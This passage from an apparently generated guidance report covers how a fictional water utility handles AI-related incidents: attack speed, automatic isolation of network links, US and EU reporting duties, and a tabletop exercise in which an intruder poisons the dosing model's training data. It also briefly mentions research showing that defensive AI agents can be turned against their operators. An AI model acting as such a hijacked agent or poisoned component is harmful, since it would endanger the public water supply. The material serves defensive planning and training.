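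According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster, target more organisations at once and try more paths into each, but the techniques and the vulnerabilities they target stay the same. Most of the alert's preventive advice is therefore familiar: taking equipment off the internet, installing security updates, restricting what each account can do, and dividing the network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach another.

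The extra speed affects the response more. Drawing on several pieces of research, SANS estimates that AI is about 47 times as fast as people at gaining higher privileges and moving through a network. At that rate, eight hours of human work would take about ten minutes. The estimate won't hold for every network, and the agents in the July incident took four days to go from first probing to a full attack. An operator might have days to notice the probing but only minutes to act once the agents find a way in.

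CISA advises organisations to write and regularly rehearse playbooks for these intrusions, and to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". For an OT operator, the testing is as important as the approval. Disconnecting the wrong server causes complaints in an office, but it could make a water utility lose control of a pumping station.

The FBI's Countershift programme makes a similar point about authority, according to Louis Eichenbaum of the security firm ColorTokens (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Harry Thomas of the security firm Frenos says in the same article that whoever gets the alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility may also have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting service. The utility should work this out beforehand. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' customer incident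 response team, recommends preparing a decision tree for containment that covers what the organisation can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing would cause.

CISA suggests playbooks for four situations: attacks on public-facing systems, compromised identities, abuse of software interfaces, and exposed passwords or keys. All four are IT problems. An operator should add one for suspected access to control equipment, which could run as follows:

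1. Cut the connections between the office network and the control network, and all remote access.
2. Take a hand sample and read the settings on the PLC's own display.
3. Disable every suspect account at the same moment. An agent that is pursuing several paths will otherwise carry on with the ones that still work.
4. Save logs and memory from the affected computers.
5. Change all passwords and keys, including those that software uses.
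6. Compare each PLC's program with a verified copy before reconnecting anything.

SANS suggests actually changing every password and key and timing it, since a written plan may not show how long this takes. CISA also advises storing logs on a separate, protected system and watching for high-volume bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.

#### The 2026 attacks on water systems

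The 2026 attacks on hundreds of American water systems are an obvious example to put in a plan, but there is no good reason yet to call them AI-run. Besides the default and missing passwords, Greig reports that many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet and were not separated from other parts of the network. An attacker doesn't need AI to log in to a device that has no password. Greig writes that AI has lowered the barrier to sophisticated attacks in general, but doesn't report that the attackers used it here, and CISA's November alert doesn't mention these attacks.

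A utility should use them as evidence that devices exposed to the internet are dangerous. Taking such a device off the internet protects it from both people and AI agents.

### Automatic isolation or human approval

Suppose an attacker's agent enters the fictional utility's office network at 3 a.m. and needs ten minutes to reach the control network. A monitor detects it after two minutes. If the on-call manager takes 45 minutes to approve isolation, the decision comes 37 minutes too late. An automatic rule could close the connection with almost eight minutes to spare.

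A serious drawback of automatic action in a plant is that a false alarm can stop a healthy process. If the monitor raises two false alarms a month and a real intruder appears once in five years, there will be 120 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm shut down the treatment works, the automatic defence would interrupt the water supply far more often than attackers would.

The best compromise is to cut all remote access and the connections between IT and OT automatically, but leave the control loops alone. A control loop consists of a sensor, a controller and the equipment the controller adjusts. At the works, the flow meter, the PLC and the dosing pumps can keep running without the office network, so if the alarm is false, the utility loses some reports and vendor support for an hour. The next table applies this rule to each connection.

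| Connection | Cut automatically? | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's remote access to the dosing recommender | Yes | Vendor support |
| Office network to the historian | Yes | Maintenance reports |
| One-way link to the pump predictor's cloud | Yes | New pump rankings |
| Recommender to the control screen | No; the operator can bypass it | Dose proposals |
| Works to distant pumping stations | Only if each station can run alone | Central control of pumps and reservoir levels |
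| PLC to the flow meter and dosing pumps | Never | Chlorine dosing |

The distant pumping stations are the hardest case, because a connection that looks like remote access may be part of a control loop. If a station's pumps depend on a level reading from a reservoir across town, cutting the link could leave them running until the reservoir overflows. The utility could install a float switch that stops the pumps locally when the reservoir is full, and set a local rule for restarting them. Until engineers have tested these controls, a person should decide whether to cut the link.

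A good trigger needs two independent signals, or one with almost no innocent explanation. A burst of network activity may only be the nightly backup, but it is much more suspicious within ten minutes of somebody switching off a security tool. A login to the decoy account could be enough by itself. The on-call manager normally decides when to cut the vendor's access, with the shift operator's agreement, so both should agree to the automatic rule in advance. The control screen should show that access has been cut, and only a person should be able to restore it.

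An attacker who learns about the rule could trigger it deliberately. The immediate harm would be small, because the plant can run without these connections, but repeated disconnections might tempt staff to disable the rule. They should investigate what keeps triggering it before they change the threshold.

Isolation also doesn't undo changes the intruder has already made. If an agent altered a PLC's program at 2:55, isolation at 3:02 leaves the altered program running the pumps, and IT security can no longer inspect it from the office. The operator still has to take a sample by hand and check the settings on site.

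Security vendors disagree about how much automation to add. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security told Zurier that defenders working at human speed are at a disadvantage against attackers working at machine speed, and called for standards on automated containment. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security warned against adding defensive AI to a broken foundation. Both pieces of advice can be followed here because a firewall can enforce the rule without AI.

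The AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) demonstrates an attack that turns popular AI agents against the people who use them for defence. If an agent has authority to isolate equipment, it could become the attacker's easiest way to stop a plant. Operators could reasonably let an AI tool recommend isolating equipment, have a fixed rule or a person carry it out, and keep the tool away from the control loops entirely.

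Cutting connections can also take down the utility's own communications, for instance if its telephones use the office network. An expert quoted by Security Magazine recommends setting up and testing radios, text-message trees and other backup channels beforehand. The night operator should have the phone list on paper.

A utility with nobody watching alerts at night can still get much of the benefit by keeping the vendor's remote access off, having the operator turn it on for each session, and using a timer to turn it off after two hours. This needs no monitor and produces no false alarms, and an agent that tries to connect at 3 a.m. will usually find that connection closed.

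## Reporting an AI incident: who must be told, and when

Legal reporting deadlines can start while staff are still isolating equipment and looking for the cause. Some reporting duties apply only if somebody attacked the plant. Others depend on how the incident affected the service or the public, so they can also cover an AI malfunction.

### Duties in the United States

Congress created the broadest American reporting duty in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022, but the duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Operators covered by the rule will then have to report a qualifying cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for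 review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November.

An operator shouldn't plan around a publication date for the final rule. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026), has missed its next target too. The details may also change. Under the 2024 proposal, the reporting duty would cover water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, which includes the fictional utility. But CISA consulted again at town halls in June, and the lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) say in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that those meetings may indicate how the agency will settle the main disputes.

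Electricity companies already have a much shorter deadline under CIP-008, a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its reporting rules apply to the more important control systems of the high-voltage grid. A company must report within one hour of determining that an incident has compromised or disrupted such a system, and by the end of the next calendar day for an attempted compromise. Reports go to CISA and to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), where the industry shares threat information. The standard defines a cyber security incident as a malicious act or suspicious event, so a strange output may count until staff find an innocent explanation.

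Drinking water rules differ in that the duty to report depends on the condition of the water, whether the cause was a blocked pump, a bad model or an intruder. Under the federal rules for systems that use rivers or lakes, a utility must tell its state regulator by the end of the next business day if the chlorine in water entering the pipes falls below 0.2 mg/L. If the level stays that low for more than four hours, the utility has also violated a treatment requirement. It must then warn customers within 24 hours if the failure amounts to an emergency, and within 30 days for most lesser treatment violations.

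### Duties in the European Union

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services, covers most medium-sized and large water suppliers. An operator must report any "significant" incident, meaning one that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning should indicate whether the operator suspects a malicious act, but the operator must report a significant incident either way. Each member state writes the directive into its own law, so the plan should use the national version.

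Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets the only reporting duty here written specifically for AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system (usually the vendor) must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The definition of a serious incident explicitly includes malfunctions, but for infrastructure, only those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure.

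The vendor normally has 15 days to report an incident to the authorities, but only ten for a death and two for an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The time can run from when the deployer, here the utility, becomes aware of the incident. If the utility waits ten days before it tells the vendor, the vendor may have only five left. The vendor can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause, so a vendor that retrains a faulty model before reporting could break the law and destroy evidence.

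Article 73 has little practical effect on infrastructure yet. Its starting date, 2 August 2026, has passed, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For AI used in infrastructure, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The most natural reading is that vendors have no high-risk systems to report on until then. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one standard as published.

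Even after that date, many systems will be exempt from the rules. A system already on the market before December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The 2030 deadline could affect a town-owned utility.

The AI Act treats AI in the water supply as high-risk if it is a "safety component". Under the amended text, a system used only to optimise performance in ways unrelated to safety doesn't qualify, but one whose failure would endanger health does. A vendor might sell the chlorine-dosing recommender as a way to save chlorine, but a bad dose can make people ill. The utility should ask for the vendor's classification in writing before an incident happens, because it affects who must report.

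Since 11 September 2026, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* has separately required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the security of their products. The utility may therefore learn about an attack on its recommender because another customer noticed it first.

### The duties side by side

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does a malfunction with no intruder count? |
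|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (final rule pending) | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | No |
| CIP-008 (electricity) | Malicious act or suspicious event affecting important grid control systems | 1 hour; end of the next day for an attempt | E-ISAC and CISA | No, once staff have ruled out an attack |
| US drinking water rules | Chlorine below 0.2 mg/L in water entering the pipes | End of the next business day; 24 hours for public notice of an emergency | State regulator; customers | Yes |
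| NIS2 | Significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | National incident response team or regulator | Yes, if the effects are serious enough |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for irreversible disruption | Market surveillance authority (the vendor reports) | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident in a product | 24-hour warning, then 72-hour notification | National incident response team and ENISA (the vendor reports) | Rarely |

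### The gap for malfunctions

CIRCIA defines an incident using the same "without lawful authority" wording as NIST's guidance and CISA's AI playbook, so its definition also doesn't cover a model that merely drifts. CISA can't easily fix this in the final rule because the wording comes from the statute.

CISA's voluntary reporting form is also biased towards attacks, so somebody reporting a drifted model would have little to enter. Mascellino reports that the version CISA introduced on 9 November has questions on malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and uses a standard framework for describing how attackers behave.

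Safety and outage rules require reports in some of these cases. The drinking water rules apply when the chlorine falls far enough. Electricity companies must tell the US Department of Energy when more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or more, whatever the cause. A company would therefore have to report a citywide blackout caused by an AI model even if nobody had tampered with the model.

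However, these rules apply only to failures that cross a physical threshold. If a drifted recommender let chlorine fall to 0.25 mg/L for six hours, none of the American duties in the table would apply, even though the vendor's other customers might soon have the same fault with dirtier water. When a safety rule does apply, the utility reports the chlorine problem, but the federal rules don't require it to mention that an AI model proposed the dose. The regulator could therefore receive 20 such reports without finding out that they involved the same product.

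### Six hours of under-dosing

Suppose the recommender proposes the lowest dose the PLC accepts, 0.5 mg/L, from 10 p.m. on Sunday to 4 a.m. on Monday. The river water is dirtier than usual and uses up all but 0.1 mg/L of the chlorine. The low-chlorine alarm is out for repair, and the operator approves each proposal. At 4 a.m. a hand sample reveals the problem, and the operator bypasses the recommender. Some of the water has reached customers, but nobody is known to be ill.

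In one version, investigators conclude on Friday that the model had drifted. In the other, they find at 10 a.m. on Friday that an intruder had altered the training data. We assume in the table that CIRCIA and the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply.

| Utility and duty | Drift | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| US: drinking water rules | Tell the state by the end of Tuesday; warn customers by 4 a.m. Tuesday if it is an emergency | The same |
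| US: CIRCIA | No report | Report to CISA by 10 a.m. the next Monday |
| EU: NIS2 | Early warning by 4 a.m. Tuesday; notification by 4 a.m. Thursday | The same, then an update on Friday that the cause was malicious |
| EU: AI Act | No report unless somebody is seriously harmed | The same |
| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | No report | The vendor reports if the intruder compromised its product |

CIP-008 covers only electricity, so it doesn't appear. The American utility has also broken the four-hour limit in both versions. If the under-dose had lasted only three hours, the utility would still have had to tell the state about the low reading.

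The earliest deadlines are the same whether drift or poisoning caused the incident, and they pass before anyone knows the cause, so a utility that waits for the investigation to finish will miss them. The CIRCIA deadline comes later because it is counted from when the utility reasonably believes that a cyber incident occurred. If IT security had found an unexplained remote login on Monday morning, the utility might have formed that belief four days earlier.

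The NIS2 entry for drift is the least certain. The directive covers events that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, and a lawyer could argue that a drifted model compromised none of these because the software ran as designed. The utility should still send the early warning, because under-chlorinated water could plainly cause considerable damage and ENISA's figures show that operators already report many system failures with no attacker. Under NIS2, notifying doesn't in itself increase the operator's liability.

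The AI Act sets a high threshold for reporting. Six hours of bad water is serious, but the utility can reverse it by correcting the dose and flushing the pipes, so the one reporting duty designed for AI incidents probably wouldn't apply unless somebody were badly hurt. Even if people fell ill, a vendor already under equivalent EU reporting duties would only have to report breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

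The utility can prepare all of these reports from one fact sheet, which staff start when they bypass a component. It should record when the problem began, when somebody noticed it, the readings, the number of people affected, the model's version, the actions taken and what remains unknown. A named person then copies the facts into each form. The plan should also list the deadlines by hour and name a deputy for each report, because the person who knows the regulator may be busy taking hand samples.

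### Voluntary sharing

A utility can report an incident even when it has no duty to, using the checklist in CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The checklist covers what happened, how staff detected it, the AI system affected, the effects, any technical signs of the attacker, and the steps taken so far. A utility could use most of it for a malfunction and leave the attacker's techniques blank. It should add the physical readings, because another water operator would want those first.

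American operators often worry that a voluntary report will become public or lead to a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share threat information properly. According to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*, it expired on 1 October 2025, and in November Congress extended it only until 30 January 2026. Because the law can lapse, the utility's lawyer should confirm that it is in force before each report that relies on it. The older and more dependable Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme can keep voluntary submissions from public disclosure, but the utility has to request the protection when it submits them.

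Sector information-sharing centres may be more useful than the government on the first day. WaterISAC serves American water utilities, and E-ISAC does the same for electricity. Their members run similar equipment, so a warning sent through them can reach operators who need to take manual samples right away. The AI Action Plan also called for a centre dedicated to AI, but a dosing model that had drifted would still concern water operators most.

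AI incident databases help with longer-term learning. The AI Incident Database collects public reports, and the research organisation MITRE accepts anonymised reports of attacks on AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incidents monitor and has a common reporting framework. The European Commission wants AI Act reporting to align with both, and has published a draft template that a utility could use now. The utility can wait until its investigation is over before submitting a database entry, and can then leave out details that would help an intruder.

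### What to say while the cause is unknown

The utility should first warn anyone who might drink the water, then notify the vendor. It should send the vendor the model version, the times of the incident, the inputs and the doses the model proposed. It should also ask the vendor to preserve its records and check whether other customers have the same problem. The utility shouldn't suggest a cause, because a vendor told that the problem is drift may retrain the model. If an intruder might be in the vendor's systems, staff should phone a known contact instead of using the support portal.

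The works should immediately call any neighbouring utility that buys its water, since that utility's customers drink the same water. Other utilities that use the same recommender need a warning they can act on, such as "Version 4.2 proposed doses that were too low for cold, cloudy water. We don't know the cause. Check your chlorine by hand before approving a low dose." This warning is useful whether the cause turns out to be drift or data poisoning. It should state who may pass it on, and leave out network addresses and the PLC's dose limits.

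Customers mainly need to know whether they can drink the water. A first notice could name the affected streets, give the advice agreed with the health regulator, and promise an update at a stated time. Until someone has looked into the cause, the utility should not say "there is no evidence of a cyberattack" or blame "an AI error". It can say "we are investigating the cause", which it won't have to retract later.

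### Should operators report more AI incidents?

The best argument for wider reporting is that a single utility sees too few failures to recognise a pattern. Suppose 40 utilities use the same recommender, and each has a 5% chance per year of a particular cold-water fault. Each would see the fault about once in 20 years and might blame the weather. Together they would see about two a year, enough for someone to notice the pattern. Wider reporting would also help establish how often AI components in infrastructure fail, which no current source does. Aviation has had a similar system since 1976, in which pilots report near-misses confidentially to NASA.

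However, mandatory reporting would burden both the utility and the agency. If the fictional utility had to report every alarm from its hourly check, a night operator would spend time filling out forms about trivial events, and most of the reports the agency received would be unhelpful. Requiring reports only for incidents with physical consequences, such as those in the top two severity levels described earlier, would avoid most of this. Reporting near-misses could stay voluntary.

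A more immediate complaint is duplication: one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). Many commenters on the CIRCIA proposal asked for a narrower scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal rules. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Whether that worked will be clear once the rule is published. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for several kinds of incident report.

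Operators also fear that reporting will expose their weaknesses. A collection of reports showing which utilities run which faulty models would give an attacker a list of targets, and an early report may describe a vulnerability that nobody has fixed. This is a strong reason to keep raw reports confidential and publish only summaries, but a weaker reason not to report at all. An attacker who has poisoned a vendor's training data already knows about the weakness, while the vendor's other customers still need to find out about it.

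Regulators could add two questions to the safety and outage reports they already receive: whether an AI component influenced the event, and which product and version it was. A separate AI reporting law would give operators another form to file without removing the duplication. The American utility in the example has to report its low chlorine anyway, so answering the questions would take its staff a few minutes. Failures below the physical reporting thresholds would still depend on voluntary reports.

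Incidents caused by a developer's own agents may need a different rule, because the victim often can't tell whose agent it was. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents like it may not be. For now, a utility that finds an unknown agent in its network should report it as an ordinary intrusion and let the authorities look for the developer.

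## Testing the plan: a worked exercise

An operator whose plan lists every contact, deadline and bypass step can still find during an incident that the vendor's number is out of date, or that nobody on shift remembers how to set the dose by hand. Exercises can expose these faults while the water is safe. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky write in *Train as you fight* (2026) that exercises revealed people inside and outside their team who were missing from the documented workflow.

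### What each kind of test can reveal

| Test | What happens | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | People talk through a scenario | Disagreements about authority, missing contacts | Whether the equipment works, how long tasks take |
| Walk-through | Staff go to the equipment and point to each switch and valve | Missing keys, wrong labels, old instructions | Whether the valve turns |
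| Simulation | Operators use a training copy of the control screen | Whether they notice a fault and react in time | Faults in the real plant |
| Live switch | The plant runs without the AI for a set period | Stuck valves, an unsuitable stored dose, tired staff | How staff react to a surprise |
| Unannounced attack test | Hired testers try to break in | Detection on an ordinary day | Anything beyond the point where the testers must stop |

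It makes sense to start with a tabletop exercise, because timing a switch to manual control is of little use while managers disagree about who may order it. For water utilities, the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Develop and Conduct a Water Resilience Tabletop Exercise with Water Utilities* offers 15 scenarios with editable manuals, and a utility could rewrite one around an AI failure.

West and Gologorsky argue that teams don't need an exact replica of their network to train well. That is probably right for security analysts, but an operator practising a bypass needs a screen with the same buttons as the real one.

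On 8 July 2026, EPA held a national drill on manual operation called "A Day without SCADA". According to WaterISAC's *EPA to Conduct 2026 National Cyber Drill Focused on Operating Without Telecommunications* (2026), EPA challenged utilities to keep operating with little or no remote SCADA access, cloud services, email or internet telephony. EPA scheduled two hours, which is long enough to find a stuck valve but too short to test whether utilities can staff a second shift.

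CISA published the results of two attack tests in August 2026, one at a water utility and one at a government organisation. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* that the utility's security staff quarantined three compromised workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The government organisation never responded effectively, partly because thousands of false positives hid the real alerts. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting its defenders act, rather than to a bigger budget.

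The utility then gave the testers the access they would have had if nobody had noticed them. The testers took over the office network and reached every employee's cloud email, but staff caught them again in the buffer zone before the control network. The utility learned a lot about its security staff, but the exercise did not show whether its operators could run the pumps by hand.

### AI exercises since 2024

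CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024. The four-hour exercise brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. Participating companies included Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Palantir, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, according to CyberScoop (2024). The FBI, NSA and other agencies also took part, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

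WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* describes the scenario as a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, in three modules that CISA has since published. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from a typical hack.

Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI, hosted the second exercise. The exercise tested a draft of CISA's AI playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Both exercises were meant to show what organisations could share during an AI incident and where their response plans needed work.

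About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. CISA says the exercises shaped the playbook it published in January 2025, but it doesn't name particular changes. The clearest link is that both concentrate on sharing information. Neither the exercises nor the playbook gives control room operators practice at running a process without its AI.

Some later exercises have been for governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional state-backed model, for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's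 account of the model's risks. A utility could have similar problems on a smaller scale if it hasn't agreed severity levels or if all its evidence comes from the vendor.

Industry and military exercises have rarely made the operator's own AI the thing that fails:

- GridEx VIII, the North American grid security exercise of November 2025, involved more than 370 organisations, according to the American Public Power Association (APPA). RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) names a sporting event, drones and military threats as parts of the scenario.
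- US lawmakers practised responding to simulated AI-enabled Chinese attacks on infrastructure in July 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.
- NATO's cyber defence centre used AI agents as tools in its November exercise, according to Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*.

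The closest match is a three-hour online tabletop exercise that the Global Resilience Federation, a non-profit, scheduled for April and June 2026. Holland & Knight's *AI Interrupted* (2026) lists the exercise's aims as finding AI dependencies, gaps in oversight and weak controls. GovEvents' *Operational Resilience Series* also lists testing the minimum level of service an organisation can maintain. Both sources are announcements, so they don't report what participants found.

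An exercise can also focus on the wrong thing. According to The Logic, a Canadian news site, the government's report on an October 2023 exercise for Canadian infrastructure companies criticised a focus on digital defences at the expense of the operational consequences. Participants in an AI exercise could easily make the same mistake by spending three hours discussing the model without discussing the water supply.

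### An exercise for the fictional utility

In this scenario, an intruder has raised six months of laboratory chlorine results in the historian by 0.4 mg/L. The vendor retrained the dosing recommender on the altered results and installed it as version 4.3. Because those results overstate how much chlorine remains after each dose, the new version recommends a dose of 0.9 mg/L, which is too low.

Technicians also use the stored laboratory results to calibrate the works' two chlorine analysers, so both read 0.4 mg/L too high. The second analyser is meant to close the outlet when chlorine falls below 0.5 mg/L.

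The players are the night operator, the on-call operations manager, IT security, the process engineer and the safety engineer. They don't know the cause of the incident. A facilitator gives them new information on cards and plays the vendor, while an observer records times. Until minute 75 the players use a training copy of the control screen. Then they switch the real dosing pumps to manual, which is done on a calm day with a spare operator watching. If a real hand sample leaves the agreed range, everyone returns to normal control. All messages carry the word "exercise" and go to the facilitator, so no regulator receives a false alarm.

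Minute 0 is 6 p.m. on a Friday.

| Minute | New information | Decision due | Good response | Typical bad response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A laboratory technician complains that the 3 p.m. sample had 0.3 mg/L of chlorine while the screen showed 0.7 | Does this need action now? | Stop approving proposals and take a hand sample | Ask for another test on Monday |
| 10 | Both analysers now show 0.55 | Which reading is right? | Ask what the analysers have in common, and wait for the hand sample | Trust two instruments over one technician |
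| 15 | The hand sample shows 0.15 | Bypass the recommender? | Bypass it, load the stored dose of 1.6 mg/L, check the pump speed, then call the manager | Wait for permission, or bypass and leave the dose at 0.9 |
| 25 | The river turned cloudy at 5:40 p.m. and began using up more chlorine | Where is the badly dosed water? | Close a valve ahead of it and supply the town from its reservoirs | Correct the dose and assume the problem is over |
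| 40 | The vendor's help desk is closed until Monday | Can the works carry on without the vendor? | Stay in fallback mode and save a copy of the model | Reinstall version 4.2 over version 4.3 |
| 60 | The technician's notebook disagrees with the historian | Is this an attack? | Call it a suspected attack, cut remote access, and copy the historian | Correct the historian straight away |
| 75 | Somebody unknown has logged in to the computer that programs the PLC | Is the PLC still trustworthy? | Run the dosing pumps by hand and call in a second operator | Trust the PLC because its screen looks normal |
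| 100 | The manager asks whether anyone outside needs to know | Who hears what tonight? | Tell the state regulator, the neighbouring utility, the vendor and other users of the product | Wait until the cause is certain |
| 180 | The vendor calls back and offers to retrain the model overnight; the manager wants to save on overtime | Restart? | Refuse until investigators have verified the records and all four approvers agree | Restart at midnight "on a trial basis" |

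The facilitator gives the hand-sample result five minutes after someone starts the sample, even if the table shows a different time.

Of the exercise's traps, the second analyser is the most likely to mislead an operator. Both analysers took their correction from the same altered records, so their readings count as one check. An operator still has good reason to be reassured when they agree, because the second analyser is a separate instrument with its own display. The protective device also depends on the second analyser, so it doesn't trigger even though the true chlorine level is 0.15.

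The card at minute 25 sets the tightest deadline. Water that left the works at 5:40 p.m. reaches the first customer at minute 70 under the earlier time budget, so somebody has to close the last suitable valve by minute 60.

To prepare for a vendor who can't be reached, the utility could borrow a method from the US Department of Energy. *Connected Under Pressure* (CESER, 2026) describes the department's September communications drill, in which organisations list primary, alternate, contingency and emergency channels. The utility's list might be, in order, the help desk, a named engineer's mobile phone, the manufacturer's security contact, and another utility that uses the same recommender. In at least one exercise, the facilitator should make all four fail to test whether the players can continue without the vendor. If they can't, the fallback mode has a fault.

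The facilitator should press for a restart at minute 180, for example by saying that the chief executive has asked twice why the works is paying for extra staff.

### Scoring two teams

Suppose two shifts play the exercise a week apart and nobody tells the second shift what happened in the first. The first two measures are timed from the technician's call. A first action counts as safe if it helps regardless of the cause, such as starting a hand sample. Manual operation counts only for as long as staff take every reading on time. The evidence list has ten items, including the running model, its training data, the unaltered data historian and the technician's notebook. Under the utility's plan, all four outside messages are due by minute 120, although the law allows until the end of Monday to notify the state regulator.

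| Measure | Target | Blue shift | Green shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first safe action | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Time to bypass | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 81 minutes |
| Manual operation sustained | 12 hours | 5 hours | 12 hours |
| Required evidence saved | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reports sent on time | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Blue shift closed the valve at minute 41, and no water below the legal limit reached a customer. Green shift trusted the second analyser, took its sample late and then waited 45 minutes for the manager's permission. It closed the valve at minute 95, 35 minutes too late. At the works' average flow of 1,250 cubic metres an hour, about 730 cubic metres of badly dosed water had already passed the valve.

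The utility should make meeting the first two targets a condition of passing, and use the other three measures to decide what to improve. If it instead averaged all five, scoring each as a percentage of its target, capped at 100%, Green shift would get 74% and Blue shift 66%, even though Green shift let unsafe water into the town.

Given Green shift's result, the plan should let the operator bypass the recommender on their own authority. If it already does, the operator either didn't know or didn't believe it, so the operations manager should tell every shift in person and post the rule beside the control screen. The plan should also list which instruments share a calibration source.

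Blue shift lost evidence because the process engineer reinstalled the old model and somebody corrected data in the historian, both trying to help. The utility could block anyone from overwriting a model until IT security confirms that it has a copy. Manual operation ended after five hours because nobody had called a relief operator and the operator on duty missed two samples in a row. The plan needs a roster of named relief operators and an agreed time to call them. The manager was trying to send every message alone, so each message needs its own sender and a deputy.

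The exercise has also exposed a fault in the works itself, regardless of which shift took part. Technicians should correct the analysers against a fresh sample instead of stored results, and the laboratory should keep a record that nobody can edit through the historian.

The next exercise should have a different cause, because if the AI is at fault every time, staff will learn to blame it without checking. For example, the technician's test chemicals could be out of date and the recommender could be right. Staff should still bypass the recommender at first. The exercise then tests whether they can find the real fault and return the recommender to service properly.

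### Do exercises improve the response to real AI incidents?

There is hardly any evidence that exercises improve how people respond to a real AI incident. The published accounts report what participants discussed and wanted, but not how they performed in a later incident. For example, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in a 2025 series of exercises about an AI crisis wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis hit. That is sensible, but it doesn't show whether people who rehearsed such a plan would do better.

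West and Gologorsky base their argument on military practice and their own experience. They illustrate progress with a hypothetical analyst who scores 50% on a technical task in four hours and, 24 days later, 75% on a comparable task in three hours. Even real scores like these might show only that the analyst had got better at that type of task. CISA's two attack tests used real organisations, but one success and one failure are not enough to separate the effect of practice from differences in staff, alerts and authority.

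Exercises are still worth running because they find definite faults, such as a wrong phone number, that should be fixed even if no one can measure the benefit. It is less certain that practice makes people faster, but the utility can check. Its hourly check on the recommender raises alarms often enough to compare how long staff take to get from alarm to hand sample in the three months before and after an exercise. A shorter time wouldn't prove that staff could handle a poisoned model, but if the time doesn't change, the exercise probably hasn't changed their habits.

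### What an outside reviewer can check in a day

A reviewer should ask people to carry out the plan's steps, since reading it mostly tests the quality of the writing. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) similarly argues that completed assessments can't establish whether today's defences and procedures will work together.

| Check | Time | Sign that the plan exists only on paper |
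|---|---|---|
| Ask a night operator, with no manager present, who may bypass the recommender | 15 minutes | The answer is a department or "it depends", with no named person |
| Call the vendor's emergency number and two deputies on the list | 30 minutes | Nobody answers, or somebody has left the company |
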